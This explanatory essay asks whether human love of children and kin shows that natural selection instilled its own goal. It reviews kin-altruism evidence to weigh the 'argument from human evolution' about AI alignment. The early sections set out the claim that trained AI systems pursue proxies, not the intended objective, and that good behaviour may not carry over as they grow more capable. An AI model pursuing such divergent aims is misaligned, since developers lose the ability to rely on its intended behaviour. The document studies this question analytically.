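# Human love of children and kin: did natural selection partly instil its own goal?

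## What is the argument from human evolution, and why does love of children matter to it?

The argument from human evolution uses human beings as evidence about artificial intelligence. Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, how well they spread their genes, yet hardly anyone sets out to spread genes. Some writers on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend) infer that training a system by some standard need not make it want to meet that standard. The best-known versions of the argument come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

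Parental love is the obvious difficulty for the argument from human evolution. Most parents care enormously about their children, many childless people want children, and people often do more for a sister or a cousin than for a stranger. These motives are much closer to the goal of spreading genes than a taste for music is, so selection may have put some of its own target into human motives. This claim, called partial internalization, can mean several things, and how well it answers the argument about AI depends on which one its defender means.

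### Fitness, relatedness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection is the process by which gene variants become more common when their carriers leave more copies of them. It has no foresight or wishes, and it doesn't require any animal to know what a gene is. Suppose a variant makes its carriers slightly better at finding food in winter. More of them survive to breed, their young inherit the variant, and after enough generations nearly every member of the population carries it.

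Some common animal behaviour is hard to explain if evolutionary success means only having offspring of one's own. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls that warn the group but draw the predator's attention to the caller. Sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Biological Altruism* traces the standard explanation to two 1964 papers by the biologist William Hamilton. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread even though helping puts the carrier at a disadvantage, because relatives are more likely than average to carry copies of the gene.

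How much better depends on relatedness, written r, which is the chance that two individuals share a given gene copy by recent descent. It is 1/2 for parent and child and for full siblings, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins. All humans have nearly identical DNA, but these fractions apply to a new variant that is still rare. As lecture notes from Texas Tech University explain, a stranger almost certainly lacks a rare variant that you carry, so the chance that another person has it is almost exactly the chance that you both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. For a full sibling, your copy came from one of your parents, and that parent had a 1/2 chance of passing the same copy to your sibling. For a cousin, your copy must have come from the parent through whom you are related (1/2), that parent's sibling must also have it (1/2), and the sibling must have passed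 it on to your cousin (1/2), which gives 1/8.

Hamilton's rule puts relatedness together with costs and benefits. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring. Say that helping would cost you one child whom you would otherwise have raised, and would let your relative raise three more. If the relative is your sibling, r × b is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favours the help. If the relative is a first cousin, it is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against it. At that price, help to a sibling has to yield more than two extra children, and help to a cousin more than eight.

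Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) is the corresponding score for a single organism. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) quotes Hamilton's method for calculating it, which starts with the individual's adult offspring, removes whatever is due to help or harm from others, and adds the individual's effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Suppose a woman has three children, one of whom survived a famine only because a neighbour fed it, and her help lets her sister raise two more children than the sister would have managed alone. The woman's inclusive fitness is 3 − 1 + (1/2 × 2) = 3. The sister's other children add nothing because they don't result from the woman's help. Birch points out that this calculation works only if each organism's reproductive success is a sum of parts, each attributable to one individual. He thinks that is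 unlikely to hold exactly in real populations, though it holds approximately under the weak selection that Hamilton thought responsible for complex adaptations. The argument about AI requires only a rough idea of inclusive fitness.

This arithmetic concerns only consequences. Biologists classify an act as altruistic by its effect on reproduction, not by any intention behind it. An animal also doesn't have to recognize its kin to help them. A bird that feeds whatever chick sits in its nest will usually be feeding its own young, though cuckoos exploit this habit by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. So Hamilton's rule concerns which behaviour spreads and leaves open which motive produces it. A parent's devotion could satisfy the rule even if the parent's motive had nothing to do with genes.

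### The argument

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing at the training task. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. With that in place, the argument is short:

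1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. (They use contraception, for example.)
3. So if developers optimize an AI system on a loss, the resulting mind need not pursue a low loss, or whatever the developers meant the loss to stand for.

The layout follows one in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay critical of the argument. The essay rejects the first premise as technically incorrect shorthand and calls the second at least misleading.

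The argument concludes only that a mind produced by optimization need not pursue what it was optimized for. One real example would establish this, and humans are one if the second premise is true. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that AI systems will almost certainly end up with aims other than the intended ones. For the human case to support this, it has to resemble AI training in the respects that mattered. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the two processes are alike in that both blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour meets a requirement. They also grant a large difference. Selection acts on a small genome, which then has to grow a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the AI directly.

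The argument took its present form over about eighteen years. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, borrowed his title from a sentence by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation-executer acts on evolved motives and habits, whereas a fitness-maximizer would work out what best spreads its genes and do that. Yudkowsky uses taste as his example. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most valuable foods. The same liking now leads them to ice cream, and someone deliberately pursuing genetic fitness would, Yudkowsky writes, never eat a cookie unless starving. He compares the taste bud to a screwdriver, whose purpose exists in its designer's head and not in the metal. The taste bud has no designer, only a long line of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. The essay discusses organisms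 and tools, not AI.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, made selection for fitness his "central analogy" for AI training and added a claim about the order of events. Ancestral apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They couldn't reason about fitness, so they could not have done either for its sake. Humans later became capable of that reasoning, but they kept the old motives and invented condoms. Soares expects that, similarly, as AI systems grow more able, their skills will carry over to new situations but the good behaviour that training gave them will not. If he is right, good behaviour in a system too limited to do otherwise is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable.

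By 2025 the argument had its own chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The summary in AI Frontiers (2025) highlights the example of sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener that gives people the sweet taste without the nourishment that explains why they like it. Soares described the general pattern on the podcast Clearer Thinking: in ancestral conditions there was a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them, and new technology made it large. The thing pursued is usually called a proxy, meaning something that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment but is not fitness itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply the account to love and friendship. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, describes both as by-products of a process that was pushing in a different direction, and adds that this origin makes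 them no less precious.

### The reply and the counter

Sweets and condoms are convenient examples because the pleasure involved is so clearly separate from fitness. The reply is that love of children is an equally good example of the opposite. For most people, producing surviving offspring is the largest single ingredient of fitness, and surviving offspring are among the things people value most. Natural selection produced this match even though it is a crude process with no understanding of minds. Training by people who know what they are aiming at might do at least as well, and an AI system with even some care for humanity might leave humanity a decent place in the world.

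A more ambitious form of the reply denies the second premise outright. In a comment on Soares that begins *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF*, Shoshannah Tekofsky called humans "mediocre IGF maximizers" whose surroundings have changed too fast for them. She reported knowing people, most of them women, who make all their major life decisions around the number and quality of their offspring, but she granted that such people seem to be a small minority at present.

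Yudkowsky and Soares counter that love of children is one more proxy for spreading genes. In *A lot of people want kids*, a section of the supplement, they mention falling birth rates and the lack of any rush to donate to sperm and egg banks, but their strongest case is a thought experiment. Suppose a treatment replaced all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness and lengthening healthy life while leaving the personality unchanged. They expect that plenty of parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, even though those parents would be giving up nearly all the genes they had passed on, because they would lose nothing they cared about.

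This is only a guess about what people would do, and a parent who commented on one of Soares's posts rejected it, saying that of course it mattered that the children had genomes. Still, the guess seems right for most people, because few mothers would probably grieve over the loss of a child's chromosomes if the child were healthy.

### Two claims that Soares keeps apart

Some of the quarrel comes from running two claims together, as Soares argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022). One is that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things they value. The other is that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He hoped that the claim about humans was uncontroversial, and allowed more room for argument about the AI. (He set aside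 a related question, whether AI systems would be cooperative by default.)

Soares supports the claim about humans with a thought experiment. Somebody offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful sights with a module that does the same job for your fitness, but better. They would also offset any resulting loss in your attractiveness to mates. A true fitness-maximizer would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he asks readers who feel the same to consider whether their objections have anything to do with how many descendants they would have.

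One commenter objected that the test cannot work, because admitting that you would trade away art for descendants makes a damaging impression. A secret fitness-maximizer would therefore also say no, perhaps even to itself. That is a fair point about the thought experiment, but if the fitness hypothesis and its rival predict the same answers, what people actually do has to decide between them. Tekofsky's disagreement turned out to be largely about the word "optimizer". In an essay now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, she explains that she had counted anything making its best attempt at a target as an optimizer, including an agent that gets there through proxies. Humans are poor optimizers of fitness in that sense, but they are not optimizers of fitness at all in the sense Soares intends, which is a mind that chooses actions for the sake of fitness.

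Under that meaning, love of children is consistent with the claim about humans, as Soares himself says, because a person can adore her children without ever thinking of genes. The love is relevant to the claim about AI, which depends on how much of a target has to get into a mind before the results are acceptable. Soares is pessimistic because he thinks two aims that agree in ordinary conditions tend to diverge when somebody pursues either one to an extreme, so a very powerful system with a nearly right goal could still produce an outcome that people would find worthless.

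### Three readings of partial internalization

What "the way human values include fitness" amounts to is itself unsettled. Someone who says that selection partly instilled its own target could mean any of the following:

1. The correlate reading: people have a motive that merely went along with fitness in the past. They respond to a baby's face, or to the child who grows up in their house.
2. The component reading: people have a motive whose object is itself a component of fitness, such as their own living offspring.
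3. The propagation reading: people place a weak but real value on the spread of their genes as such.

Two cases separate them. In one, a hospital accidentally swaps two newborns and the parents find out years later. In the other, a child receives the treatment that replaces DNA. In each case, the question is whether the parents have lost something the motive was about.

| Reading | Newborns swapped | DNA replaced |
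| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlate | No loss | No loss |
| Component | Loss | No loss |
| Propagation | Loss | Loss |

Real parents could easily have more than one of these motives. A couple who learned of a swap might be desperate to find their biological child and still love the one they had raised.

If only the correlate reading is true, the reply has very little force. Parental love is then another example for the argument from evolution, like the sweet tooth. It has stayed closer to its old effects than the sweet tooth has, but only because nobody has yet invented a substitute that satisfies it without those effects, as sucralose satisfies the sweet tooth without providing calories.

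The component reading supports the reply. On this reading, selection would have produced minds that care, for its own sake, about something that is part of the definition of inclusive fitness. In the discussion of Tekofsky's essay, one remark is that this care is intrinsic, and that although evolution put it there for reasons of fitness, "that doesn't make them your reasons". A fitness-maximizer would value a child as a means, and would lose interest in one who could never reproduce or help relatives do so. Parents do not generally behave like that. Their unconditional love therefore counts against the idea that people pursue fitness, but in favour of the idea that selection instilled part of its target. This does not address Soares's worry about extremes, because people can pursue one component of fitness at the expense of all the others.

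Only the propagation reading would show that selection instilled its own target, even if only faintly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their supplement that a handful of people may robustly care about propagating their genes, but they doubt some of those who claim to. A man who fathers as many children as he can may just enjoy beating other men, and he might compete just as hard over DNA-free children if those became the norm.

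## How closely does care for children and relatives follow shared genes?

Researchers have tried to measure whether, and how steeply, people's help to relatives declines with relatedness. Even if help matched relatedness perfectly, that would not show which of the correlate, component and propagation readings is right. All three predict the same behaviour in an ordinary family, where the children a couple raise are also their offspring and carry their genes. Real cases in which a child fits only some of these descriptions, such as those involving adoptions, hospital mix-ups and identical twins, are rare but more informative about what the motive is aimed at.

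### Rescues, pain and money

Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people whom they would help in hypothetical situations. When lives were at stake, participants favoured close kin, and they chose a woman who could still have children over one past menopause. For everyday favours, they gave less weight to kinship and preferred the very young or the very old, the sick and the poor. This makes evolutionary sense, because a rescue affects reproduction far more than an errand does. But participants risked nothing by saying they would risk their lives for a brother. Anybody who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would also prefer the younger woman.

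In *Kinship and altruism* (2007), Madsen, Tunney and colleagues had participants endure real pain to earn money for relatives. Participants leaned against a wall as though sitting on a chair, with thighs and calves at right angles, for as long as they could bear. The position hurts, and it hurts much more after about 100 seconds. The longer a participant held it, the more money the experimenters sent to one person, whom they named before each trial. The experimenters chose only biological relatives aged 16 to 45 who did not live with the participant.

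In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40 pence for every 20 seconds they lasted. They lasted longest when the money was for themselves, and longer for a parent or sibling than for relatives such as aunts and nephews (r = 1/4). Madsen and colleagues found no reliable difference between how long students lasted for those relatives and for cousins, and the men lasted longer for cousins. In the second experiment, 40 London students also earned money for a best friend of the same sex and for a children's charity. Effort again rose with relatedness overall, though the students did about as much for a parent or sibling as for themselves. The third experiment was carried out with Zulu people in South Africa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that participants in both cultures favoured closer kin, but that effort did not rise in a perfectly linear way with relatedness.

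Hamilton's rule doesn't require the time someone endures pain for a relative to rise linearly with relatedness (r). Suppose that the pain of each further second doubles every 20 seconds, and that a person stops when it outweighs r times the value of the money to the relative. Halving r then makes them stop 20 seconds sooner, so they would endure 20 seconds less for an aunt than for a sister, and 20 seconds less again for a cousin. An experiment with 24 students could easily miss a difference of that size, so the failure to find one is weak evidence against graded care. The stakes were also small, since 100 seconds against the wall in Oxford earned a relative £2.

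Wills involve far more money, and they usually reflect what people really intend. Smith, Kish and Crawford (1987) analysed 1,000 wills from British Columbia and found that closer genetic relatives tended to receive more. Webster (2004), in *Human Kin Investment as a Function of Genetic Relatedness and Lineage*, noted that direct-line relatives with r = 1/2, who in a will are mostly children, received 38.6% of these estates on average, while siblings, who also have r = 1/2, received less than 8%. Relatedness alone can't explain why children received about five times as much as siblings.

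Age could explain some of this, because a dead person's siblings are often too old to have more children. To check, Webster asked students to divide an imaginary lottery prize among their blood relatives and adjusted the results for the relatives' ages. He also analysed 74 wills from 1954, adjusting for generation because the wills did not give ages. The table shows the share his model predicts for one relative of each kind.

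| Relative | r | Lottery (133 students) | Wills (74 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent or child | 1/2 | 27.4% | 46.8% |
| Sibling | 1/2 | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Grandparent or grandchild | 1/4 | 9.1% | 28.5% |
| Aunt, uncle, niece or nephew | 1/4 | 5.4% | 34.4% |

The students' choices follow relatedness quite well, with an extra preference for relatives in the direct line. The pattern in the wills is much less clear. Nieces and nephews appear to receive more than siblings, but that difference could easily be chance, and Webster found no reliable overall effect of relatedness in this small sample. *Lineage, Sex, and Wealth as Moderators of Kin Investment* (2008) covers more than 1,000 British Columbian wills and reports a positive effect of relatedness, again stronger in the direct line.

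A bequest may also have little to do with kinship itself. Francesconi (2015) lists three motives that economists have proposed: altruism, exchange, and a "genetic child" hypothesis drawn from evolutionary psychology. In an exchange, for example, a daughter may inherit the house because she spent ten years looking after her father. Custom also matters, since many societies expect property to pass to children. So the wills are good evidence that people favour close relatives when large sums are at stake, but they don't help much in explaining why.

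The preference for the direct line fits the component reading better than the propagation reading. A parent who cares about his own children in particular has a reason to prefer a son to an equally related brother of the same age and prospects, but someone who values copies of his genes for their own sake does not (leaving aside any doubt about whether the brother is a full one).

### Twins as aunts and uncles

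Identical twins let researchers compare relatives who have the same family role but differ in relatedness. Because identical twins share all their genes, a woman is as closely related to her identical twin's daughter as to her own (r = 1/2). Her relatedness to a fraternal twin's daughter is only 1/4, the same as to any other niece.

Segal and her co-workers have used this contrast for years. In *Twins Reared Apart and Twins in Families* (Segal, Montoya and Becker, 2018), 470 twins filled in a questionnaire about how close they felt to their nieces and nephews, with lower scores meaning greater closeness. The 362 identical twins averaged 22.26 and the 108 fraternal twins 25.81. The difference is moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations, and in the direction Hamilton's theory predicts.

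Twins also felt closer to a twin sister's children than to a twin brother's (22.37 against 26.45). Segal and colleagues had predicted this because a man can't be certain that his partner's children are his, whereas a woman knows which children are hers. But mothers often organize family visits, so an aunt may feel closer to her sister's children simply because she sees them more.

The difference between identical and fraternal twins could also arise because identical twins tend to be close to each other, and someone who talks to her sister every day will get to know her sister's children. Nearly nine in ten participants were women, and all of them had volunteered, some at a festival for twins. Closeness to the child correlated at 0.58 with perceived similarity, so the twins may have been responding to the child's resemblance to them rather than to relatedness itself.

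Shared upbringing can't be the whole explanation, however. Segal, Hershberger and Arad (2003), in *Meeting One's Twin*, studied 44 identical and 33 fraternal pairs of twins who had grown up apart and later found each other. The identical twins felt closer and more familiar to each other than the fraternal twins did. Since they had no shared childhood, they were probably responding to likeness in looks and temperament. Likeness is a cue to shared genes, but people also often like strangers who resemble them.

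A more telling comparison would be between an identical twin's feelings for her twin's daughter and her feelings for her own daughter. A woman who valued her genes as such should be equally devoted to both. The post *How identical twin sisters feel about nieces vs their own* raises this case and reports hearsay that twin sisters usually care more about their own children. It would be astonishing if that were false. Several commenters saw nothing to explain, because they think a mother loves the child she carried and brought up, regardless of her niece's DNA.

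### Stepchildren

If parental care depends on kinship, stepchildren should fare worse than genetic children. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who began publishing on this question in the 1980s, reported that stepfathers killed young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. They argued that parental love ordinarily holds back the anger and exhaustion that small children provoke, and that a man who doesn't feel that love lacks the restraint. They did not claim that selection had favoured killing stepchildren.

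Critics have disputed both the size of the effect and its cause. In 2000 Hans Temrin and colleagues reported finding no excess risk to stepchildren in Swedish homicide records. Daly and Wilson replied that the comparison had combined children of all ages. Infants are in the greatest danger and seldom have a stepparent, so a real effect among small children can be hidden in the combined figures. The philosopher David Buller suggested that the records might be biased, since officials may be quicker to suspect violence when a child dies in the care of a man who is not the father.

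Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson re-examined the British evidence in *Child Homicides by Stepfathers* (2019). Using updated homicide and population figures, they estimated that young stepchildren were about 16 times as likely to be killed by their stepfathers as genetic children were by their fathers. The ratio fell to about 6 when they adjusted for the men's ages, because younger men are more dangerous both as stepfathers and as genetic fathers. They found no extra risk for stepchildren above the age of four.

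A sixfold difference is still large, but it is far smaller than a hundredfold one. It might shrink further if researchers could also adjust for poverty or criminal history, because men who move in with the mother of a toddler probably differ from other fathers in more than age. Homicide rates are also a poor measure of ordinary affection, since very few stepfathers ever seriously harm a child and many love their stepchildren.

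Comparing stepfathers with genetic fathers can't show whether a man's feelings for a child depend on early contact or on knowing that the child is genetically his. A stepfather usually missed the pregnancy, the birth and the first months, and he also knows that the child isn't his. If he feels less than a genetic father would, either could explain it. Adoptive parents also know that the child isn't genetically theirs, but they often start with a baby, and they chose to have that child. Stepparenting and adoption therefore aren't equivalent, even though relatedness is zero in both.

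### How people recognize kin

People can't see who shares their genes, so selection could only make them help relatives by working through cues they could notice. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that a child couldn't learn from experience which cues indicate kinship, because she would already need to know who her relatives were to check the cues. Selection must therefore have built in a response to some cues that were reliable in the ancestral environment.

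One proposal is that people recognise their siblings by two cues. The first is seeing your own mother care for a newborn. A baby she nurses is almost certainly her child, and so your sibling. Only an older child can see this, because a younger sibling wasn't there when the older one was born. Younger siblings therefore have to rely on the second cue, which is how many years the two children lived together while growing up. Parents in foraging societies kept their children near them, so a child who was always around was probably a brother or sister.

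On this model, the mind combines the cues into an estimate of how closely related you are to each familiar person, which Lieberman and colleagues call a kinship index. A high estimate makes you more willing to help the person and repelled by the thought of sex with them. Both effects would have been useful to our ancestors. The sexual aversion would have helped them avoid having children with close relatives, who are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant than other children are.

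This leads to the distinctive prediction that years of living together should matter if someone never saw the sibling as a newborn in the mother's care, and much less if they did. The same pattern should hold for helping and sexual aversion.

To test it, Lieberman and colleagues questioned more than 600 people. They measured helping by asking 154 students how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. They measured sexual aversion by asking people how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. In a separate task, 186 people ranked 19 wrongs, including sex between a brother and sister the participant did not know.

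When the newborn cue was missing, people who had lived longer with a sibling helped that sibling more, felt more disgust at the thought of sex with them, and condemned incest between others more strongly. Help and disgust were high when the cue was present, regardless of how many years the siblings had lived together. Among 128 pairs in which an older sibling rated a younger one, the newborn cue correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for shared years. Shared years correlated with helping at 0.24, but this dropped to 0.04 after they controlled for the newborn cue.

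Participants' views about incest correlated with the years they had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with the years they had lived with one of the same sex (a correlation of −0.01). This is evidence against the possibility that years together merely reflect a stable or traditional home, which might produce both generous siblings and strict views about incest. Such a home should have had the same effect whatever the sibling's sex. However, the same-sex comparison included only 30 people, and the research is correlational, as Lieberman and colleagues acknowledge.

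Lieberman and colleagues counted participants as having the newborn cue if they had lived with the sibling from birth and were certain that the two of them shared a biological mother. So the measure partly consists of a belief about kinship, which makes it harder to separate what people saw from what they thought. The newborn cue still predicted helping after the researchers controlled for beliefs, which is some reassurance.

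Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the helping part in six samples from the United States, Belgium, Argentina and the Caribbean island of Dominica. Their analyses covered about 800 people and 1,356 pairs of siblings. In the Dominican village, where many homes had no electricity and most people grew food for themselves, the researchers asked participants, among other things, whether they would serve some or all of a sibling's jail sentence.

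In five of the six samples, shared years correlated with helping at between 0.35 and 0.63 when the newborn cue was missing, but did not reliably predict helping when it was present. The Argentine sample showed a similar but weaker pattern that was not statistically significant. One of the Californian samples may not be independent of the 2007 sample, because the two closely match in age range, average and spread. This is a good record for a psychological finding, and the Dominican result is especially helpful because most research of this kind relies on students.

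Sznycer and colleagues also tested a paternal version of the newborn cue: seeing your father live with your mother and the new baby. This could help to distinguish a full sibling from a half sibling, but it had no detectable effect. That may be because the father's presence is a less reliable sign of kinship than the maternal cue. They cite estimates that between 2% and 9% of men in foraging populations unknowingly raise another man's child. But some of their tests were too small to rule out a modest effect, so children may make some use of the paternal cue.

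People give some weight to being told that someone is a relative, but this seems to be a weak basis for affection. One commenter on the post about twin sisters observed that before DNA testing, you had only somebody's word that an unfamiliar cousin was related to you. If that word were enough to produce real devotion, con artists would pose as long-lost relatives much more often than they do.

Yet people also extend the psychology of genetic relatedness to unrelated people through culturally acquired kinship systems, as McNamara and Henrich (2016) describe in *Kin and Kinship Psychology both influence cooperative coordination in Yasawa, Fiji*. A man may have obligations to dozens of "brothers" with whom he shares few recent ancestors.

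### When the cues are wrong

Belding's ground squirrels seem to recognize kin by both shared upbringing and scent. Sznycer and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers moved newborn squirrels between litters. Squirrels raised together were equally peaceful towards each other as adults whether or not they were related. But sisters raised apart were less aggressive towards each other than unrelated females raised apart, apparently because they recognized a similar scent. So a squirrel can recognize a sister it has never met, but it can also mistake an unrelated nestmate for a sister.

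Humans make the same mistake. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children of about the same age grew up together in communal groups. Nobody forbade them to pair up, but they seldom married each other. In Taiwan, some families adopted an infant girl, raised her alongside their son, and later required the two to marry. These marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than other marriages did.

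Sznycer and colleagues report that unrelated children who grow up in this way are also more altruistic towards each other, as the kinship index would predict. Some scholars dispute the interpretation of these cases, and low fertility is an indirect measure of sexual aversion. A bride whose adoptive family treated her badly might have been unhappy in her marriage for other reasons. Still, the survey results support the same interpretation, and they don't depend on marriage records.

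Knowing that a sibling is not a genetic relative doesn't necessarily stop people from responding to them as kin. Lieberman and colleagues looked at people who believed that their sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. Years of living together predicted both helping and sexual aversion in these people too. In the full sample, beliefs about relatedness predicted little once the researchers controlled for years of living together.

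The replication by Sznycer and colleagues is less clear-cut. In its larger analyses, degree of relatedness predicted helping even after the researchers controlled for both cues and for the difference in age. Going by their coefficients for people without the newborn cue, the difference between a full sibling and a stepsibling mattered about as much as 8 extra years of living together in one pair of samples, and roughly 15 to 20 in the other. Perhaps people care about kinship itself as well as its cues, or perhaps full siblings share something else the researchers did not measure, such as a family resemblance.

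Adoption shows that people can care strongly for children they aren't related to. Segal and colleagues attribute the abandonment of hundreds of thousands of infant girls in China to the one-child policy and the cultural preference for sons. The parents who gave up these girls had a relatedness of 1/2 to them, while the foreign couples who adopted many of them and raised them as daughters had a relatedness of zero. The Chinese parents were under severe pressure, so giving up their daughters doesn't show that they felt nothing for them. But the example makes it hard to argue that a genetic tie is either necessary or sufficient for parental care.

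Babies switched at birth are more revealing than adopted children because their parents believe they are raising their own offspring. Segal and colleagues count nine documented cases worldwide that involve twins. In every case, the truth emerged because someone mistook one identical twin for the other. On Gran Canaria, a family friend mistook a customer in a clothing shop for a 28-year-old woman she knew, who was the customer's identical twin. In Colombia, four young men who had grown up as two pairs of supposedly fraternal twins learned at 25 that they were two pairs of identical twins. Despite years of daily contact, the parents had not detected that a child carried none of their genes.

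In a case from Puerto Rico, the families discovered the switch when the children were 18 months old, and each child went back to its biological parents. The mother and father who later gave interviews had found the exchange traumatic because they were so attached to the child whom they had raised. Both halves of this story matter. The attachment had formed to the wrong child and did not dissolve when the parents learned the truth, which is what the correlate reading predicts. But the families did make the exchange, at great emotional cost, and they would have had little reason to do so if biological parenthood had meant nothing to them. (Law and social expectation may have left them little choice, so one shouldn't lean on this too heavily.)

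DNA tests now give parents and siblings a far better guide to shared genes than any cue our ancestors had, but most people show limited interest in the tests. Maternity wards don't routinely check who the father is, and there is no obvious demand from new fathers for them to start. A man who already suspects that a child isn't his may care intensely about the answer, and Sznycer and colleagues cite research indicating that such men invest less in the child. But his concern could be about offspring, his partner's fidelity or having been deceived, rather than about genes.

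Full siblings are a cleaner example. They share half their variable DNA on average, but the actual fraction differs from pair to pair, and a consumer DNA test can estimate it well. Someone who valued her own gene copies would want to know which of her brothers had more of them and would at least be tempted to favour him, but it is hard to imagine anyone changing a will because of such a test.

### Why devotion to a child has limits

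Natural selection does not favour unlimited devotion to any one child, as the biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974 in his theory of parent-offspring conflict. Parents wean their children, ration their attention and sometimes refuse to pay for things, but these limits need not mean that selection failed to make parents care enough.

Consider a mother who could nurse her toddler for another year. Suppose that this would raise the toddler's expected number of surviving offspring by b, and that the delay would cost her next child c. She has a relatedness of 1/2 to each of them, so extra nursing raises her inclusive fitness only if

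1/2 × b > 1/2 × c, or simply b > c.

The toddler's position is different. It has a relatedness of 1 to itself and 1/2 to a full sibling, so the extra year raises its inclusive fitness as long as

b > 1/2 × c.

If further nursing gives a toddler a benefit (b) of 0.2 and the mother's next child a loss (c) of 0.3, selection favours a mother who stops, because b is less than c. It also favours a toddler who protests, because b is more than 0.15, which is c multiplied by the relatedness of 1/2 between full siblings. If the next child will have a different father, relatedness is only 1/4, so selection favours protest even when the half sibling would lose almost four times what the toddler gains.

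Sznycer and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why children can't simply rely on their mother's word about whom to help. A mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another is equally related to all three, so selection favours her encouraging each child to value the others as much as itself. But a son's inclusive fitness would be higher if he valued his own welfare twice as much as his full brother's and four times as much as his half sister's, so her advice, however loving, isn't a neutral guide to his genetic interests.

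A parent who stops giving at some point may be doing what selection favours. Devotion to a child who will never reproduce is harder to explain under the propagation reading, especially when the parents' other children get less because of it.

### Which reading does this support?

A person can rely on cues without valuing the cues themselves. A prospector who looks for yellow metal wants gold, and he throws away pyrite once he recognizes it. Similarly, people identify their kin by years spent together and the presence of a newborn, but this alone does not show that they care about nothing deeper. The test is how they react when they discover that a cue has misled them.

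Parents mostly stay attached to children who they know don't share their genes. The Puerto Rican parents grieved for the children they gave back, and adoptive parents know from the start that they aren't the genetic parents. Stepsiblings who grew up together also remain attached. People show little interest in better information about their genes, even when it becomes cheap. This is strong evidence against the propagation reading, on which people value the spread of their genes, as a description of most people. It doesn't prove that nobody places a small value on it, because a strong attachment could easily hide a weak preference.

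Choosing between the correlate and component readings is harder. Attachment appears to follow the correlate reading, since it forms in response to cues and largely persists after people discover that the cues were wrong. But people also seem to care whether a child is really theirs. They favour children over equally related siblings, suspicious fathers invest less, and actual kinship still predicted help between siblings after Sznycer and colleagues had controlled for the main cues. Most plausibly, many people have both motives, and the cue-driven attachment is usually the stronger once they have lived with a child. However, much of the detailed evidence comes from siblings. A mother who has just given birth has less need than a younger brother to work out who her relatives are, so her love could be aimed more directly at her child than his is at his sister.

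## Do people want children, or the things that used to lead to children?

Parents can become attached only to a child who already exists or is on the way, so some earlier motive has to lead to the child. That motive may be a desire for a child or a desire for sex, which can lead to a baby whether or not the couple want one. The two desires have much the same result without contraception, but sexual desire alone leads to far fewer births when couples use it, so the birth rate becomes a rough measure of how much people want children.

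This matters for the component reading, according to which people have a motive aimed at their own living offspring. A father may be devoted to his two children and not want a third. His love is for those two, but his fitness also depends on how many children he has.

### What selection needed before contraception

People lived as foragers for about 99 per cent of human existence, as the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker points out in *Against Nature*, and had no effective contraception. Foragers who wanted sex would therefore usually end up with babies, and those who loved their babies would be more likely to keep them alive. A separate wish to have children would have added little, so selection for it may have been weak.

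Pinker includes children among the things that people evolved to enjoy, but someone can enjoy children without planning to have any. In a debate with the biologist Steven Rose, Pinker explained voluntary childlessness by two ordinary parts of the mind, sexual desire and the ability to reason about cause and effect. Given contraception, people can use that reasoning to satisfy the desire without having a baby. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this as typical, saying that whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without reproduction, they have accepted it.

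Foster (2000), in *The Limits to Low Fertility*, argued that people have an evolved disposition to nurture rather than to have children as such, but that they can notice this disposition and turn it into a conscious wish for a child. Foster concluded that birth rates had probably already fallen as far as they would go, because the need to nurture, together with social pressure, would make most women want at least one child.

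Birth rates have since fallen much further in some countries. South Korea's rate of 0.72 births per woman in 2023 was the lowest any country had recorded, according to Space Daily's *In 2025, South Korea's fertility rate was just 0.8 births per woman* (2026). Foster's forecast was wrong, but she may still be right about the motive. A need to nurture isn't a need for a particular number of children, and perhaps people can satisfy it without having any.

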